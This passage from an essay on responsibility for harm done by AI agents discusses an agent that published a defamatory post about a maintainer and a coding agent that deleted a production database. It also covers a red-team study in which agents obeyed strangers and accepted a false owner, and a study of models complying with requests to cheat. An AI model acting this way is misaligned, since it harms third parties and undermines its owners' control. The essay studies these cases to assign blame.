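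The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to blog often so that they could read about its work there instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before the agent published it.

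Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that this is broadly true, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was only pretending to be an agent. The agent was active day and night for 59 hours, and Shambaugh found that the attack came eight hours in. It also wrote its posts faster than a person could have researched and written them. But the operator is anonymous, and nobody can check the statement.

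The operator is plainly to blame if they ordered the attack, but they are also to blame if the statement is true. The file that defined the agent's personality included the description "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to let people "bully or intimidate" it. It also had rules against being an asshole and leaking private information, followed by the words "everything else is fair game". The agent could edit this file, and the operator doesn't know when some of the lines appeared.

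Still, the operator knew that the agent could publish anything and would be offering code to strangers, who often reject code. The operator could have foreseen that the agent would insult one of them in public, at least if the operator had read the file. Reviewing its posts as drafts would have taken a few minutes a day.

The case for holding the operator responsible is even stronger for the days after the attack. An online attack keeps doing harm as long as people can read it, so the operator had plenty of time to take it down. When the agent reported complaints about the post, the operator told it only to "act more professional", then left the agent running for six days. The operator knew about the harm and had the power to stop it, and anyone who puts an agent online under their control has a duty to stop the harm it does.

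The other parties had less control or less information. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, so its developers couldn't switch this agent off. However, their default personality file encouraged agents to have opinions and allowed them to rewrite the file. The model providers could have cut off access, but the operator switched between several of them, so none saw all of the agent's activity. GitHub, which hosted the agent's code and blog, could see its public posts and suspend its account. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve a public record. The account then became inactive. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports the operator's explanation.

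### Many hands and the small print

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Outsiders may be unable to find out who did what, or they may know but find that nobody did enough to deserve much blame.

PocketOS is a milder case, because the main contributions are known and several could have been decisive. A separate backup or a delay at Railway would have saved the data. But everyone relied on someone else's precaution. Crane relied on Cursor's safeguards and Railway's backups, Railway relied on its customers to read the documentation and guard their credentials, and Cursor relied on its users to check what the agent did.

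Relying on someone else is a good excuse only when the reliance is reasonable. Railway was encouraging customers to connect AI agents to its service, according to Crane, so it should have expected commands from software that hadn't read its warnings.

Terms of service define who is accountable in practice for what an agent does to code, as Treude (2026) points out in a comparison of AI coding tools. ConductAtlas, a website that summarises companies' terms, reports that Cursor's terms from January 2026 made users solely responsible for evaluating and acting on its suggestions. Under a later version of Cursor's *Terms of Service*, users who turn on a feature that runs code without anyone reviewing it accept all the risks, including data loss, and are "solely responsible for any impact". Cursor also warns, in a clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, that AI models can struggle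 with tasks that require judgment. Crane points out that Cursor's documentation describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop an agent from damaging live systems.

A clause like Cursor's may determine whether the vendor or the user bears a loss, but it can't transfer blame, just as the general's blank check couldn't. It can, however, affect what each side had reason to know. A clause that mentions data loss gives the user some warning and makes it hard for the vendor to say that nobody expected it.

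Other vendors are rewriting their terms too. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, says in *Updates to legal terms* that it wants to "clarify shared responsibility" when an AI acts on a customer's account. Shared responsibility describes these cases more accurately than sole responsibility, but it matters which precautions each side has agreed to take.

### Agents that obey strangers

Vendors assume in their terms that the user is in charge of the agent. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested what happens when other people can talk to it. They set up OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines, with email accounts, a shared chat server and unrestricted power to run commands. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

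Several of the failures involved people who weren't the owner:

- **A destroyed email set-up.** A researcher asked an agent to keep a secret, then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it wiped its own email set-up, which its owner had to reinstall. The secret was still in the mailbox.
- **Leaked emails.** An agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the text of nine.
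- **A false owner.** A researcher changed his display name to the owner's. The agent noticed this in their existing conversation, but believed it in a new private one. It then deleted its memory files and let him reassign control of it.
- **An endless conversation.** A researcher told two agents to reply to each other. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge.

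Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents "do not reliably behave as if they are accountable" to their owners, and try to satisfy whoever is putting pressure on them. The study can't show how often this happens, because the researchers were looking for failures and the owners had imposed few limits. The agents also refused some requests, such as one to forge the sender of an email.

Even so, the false owner is a serious problem for the deployment argument, which assumes that whoever deployed the agent controls it. Here a stranger had more control than the owner, who didn't know about the conversation. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the researcher, the agent, its owner, the developers of OpenClaw or the model provider could be at fault for the wiped email set-up, but they leave the question open.

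Outside an experiment, a stranger who knowingly talks an agent into destroying its owner's email would be the first person to blame. The owner would share the blame for harm to other people if he should have known that strangers could give the agent orders, which is easier to foresee after this study.

The owner's authority worked when he used it. A researcher pressed one agent to leave the chat server, and for over an hour the agent kept agreeing to go. Then its owner told it that the server was its own, and it stayed. An owner who is paying attention may therefore have plenty of control, but agents are most useful to owners who are busy with other things.

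### When a vague instruction is a choice

The Matplotlib operator's defence was that they had said very little to the agent. Saying very little can be a way of asking for something. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Each person saw ten rolls and could earn more by lying.

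In the first study, they randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways. In the second, which had 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it, and about half did. The results were very similar:

| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
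| They told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A die roll has only one correct report, so a program could earn people more only by misreporting. Anyone who understood the game and turned the dial towards profit was asking for lies, even though they never had to write "report a six when I roll a two". They are to blame for those lies, even though the program chose which ones to tell.

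The stakes were tiny, and most people don't instruct an AI agent by setting a dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, and they described only about a quarter of these instructions as asking for any cheating. Some requests were hints. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes someone who told the machine to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

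Köbis and colleagues also compared how people and language models responded to requests for full cheating, in the die game and in a similar one about tax. People complied about 25% to 40% of the time, even though they were paid to do so. The models, which are now old, complied about 95% of the time in the die game and 60% in the tax game. A user has less reason to expect a refusal, or even an awkward question, from a machine than from an employee, so a hint to a machine is closer to an order.

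But a vague instruction isn't always a disguised request. The Matplotlib operator had nothing obvious to gain from an attack on Shambaugh, so "you respond, dont ask me" looks more like carelessness. Crane's project rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless someone asked for them. A user is culpable for giving a vague instruction when they know, or should know, what harm the agent is likely to do with the freedom it has.

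### How much an ordinary user can be expected to know

The best argument for blaming users is that they benefit from an agent's work and decide what it can reach. Crane chose to run the agent where it could find a working credential, and he knew better than Cursor or Railway how much his customers depended on the data. Those customers had no say, and he didn't need to understand AI to protect them. A backup with another company limits the damage whether an agent, a thief or a tired employee causes the loss, and a user can keep one without knowing how likely a loss is.

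But users often can't assess the risk, even when they try. Crane paid for what he regarded as the best model on the market, wrote safety rules and relied on safeguards that the vendor advertised. He got no warning of what his credential could do. Yue works on AI for a living and tested her agent first, but the fault appeared only when the inbox was large. A vendor can also learn more from accidents than a small firm can, because it has thousands of customers whose accidents it can study.

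Crane's attack on Cursor slightly weakens his own excuse. He lists earlier incidents, including one in December 2025 in which an agent kept running commands after its user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". If these were as well known as he suggests, he could have found them too. But most people look for such stories only after something has gone wrong, and Cursor was in a much better position to act on them.

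Crane's ignorance excuses him for not predicting that the agent would delete the database using a credential for managing web addresses, but not for having no recent backup elsewhere, because losing a database is a familiar accident and backups are easy to make. A court would weigh much the same facts in a negligence claim. Crane therefore deserves some blame, but less than Railway, which designed the permanent deletion and the credential that could trigger it. The Matplotlib operator deserves more blame than Crane, because ignorance can't explain the operator's conduct in the six days after the attack.

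### When nobody holds the switch

For several days, Shambaugh didn't know whom to ask to stop the agent that had attacked him. Its operator was anonymous but could still switch it off, so they were no less to blame. But Shambaugh had no one to sue or demand an explanation from. He wants rules that make operators liable, make agents traceable to their owners, and require platforms to enforce both. Such rules would help when an owner is hidden, if platforms could enforce them without exposing every harmless user's identity.

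The case is harder when the owner has died. Suppose a man who lives alone sets up an agent to campaign against a local developer, pays for a year's hosting and dies in March. In June the agent begins to accuse the developer's staff of crimes they didn't commit. He chose to deploy the agent, but he can no longer switch it off or answer for it. His estate might have to pay damages. Whether he was to blame depends on whether he should have foreseen that the agent might make false accusations or keep running with nobody to check it.

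Agents can easily keep running after their owners stop paying attention. By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs doing, and some agents that Shapira and colleagues tested responded to short requests by starting background tasks with no end. The simplest precaution is an expiry date, after which the agent stops unless its owner renews it. Someone who leaves an agent running indefinitely, with permission to write to strangers, has little excuse for not setting one.

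After the man's death, the hosting company and the model provider can still stop the agent, but at first they don't know of any reason to. Once one of the staff complains and shows them what the agent has written, a company that does nothing is responsible for letting it continue. The man's heirs are in a similar position if they find the agent and have the password.

If the agent runs an open model on a computer in the dead man's flat, the model's developer can't switch it off. Until somebody finds the computer, the staff can ask websites to remove the accusations one at a time, but they can't ask anyone to stop the agent from writing more.
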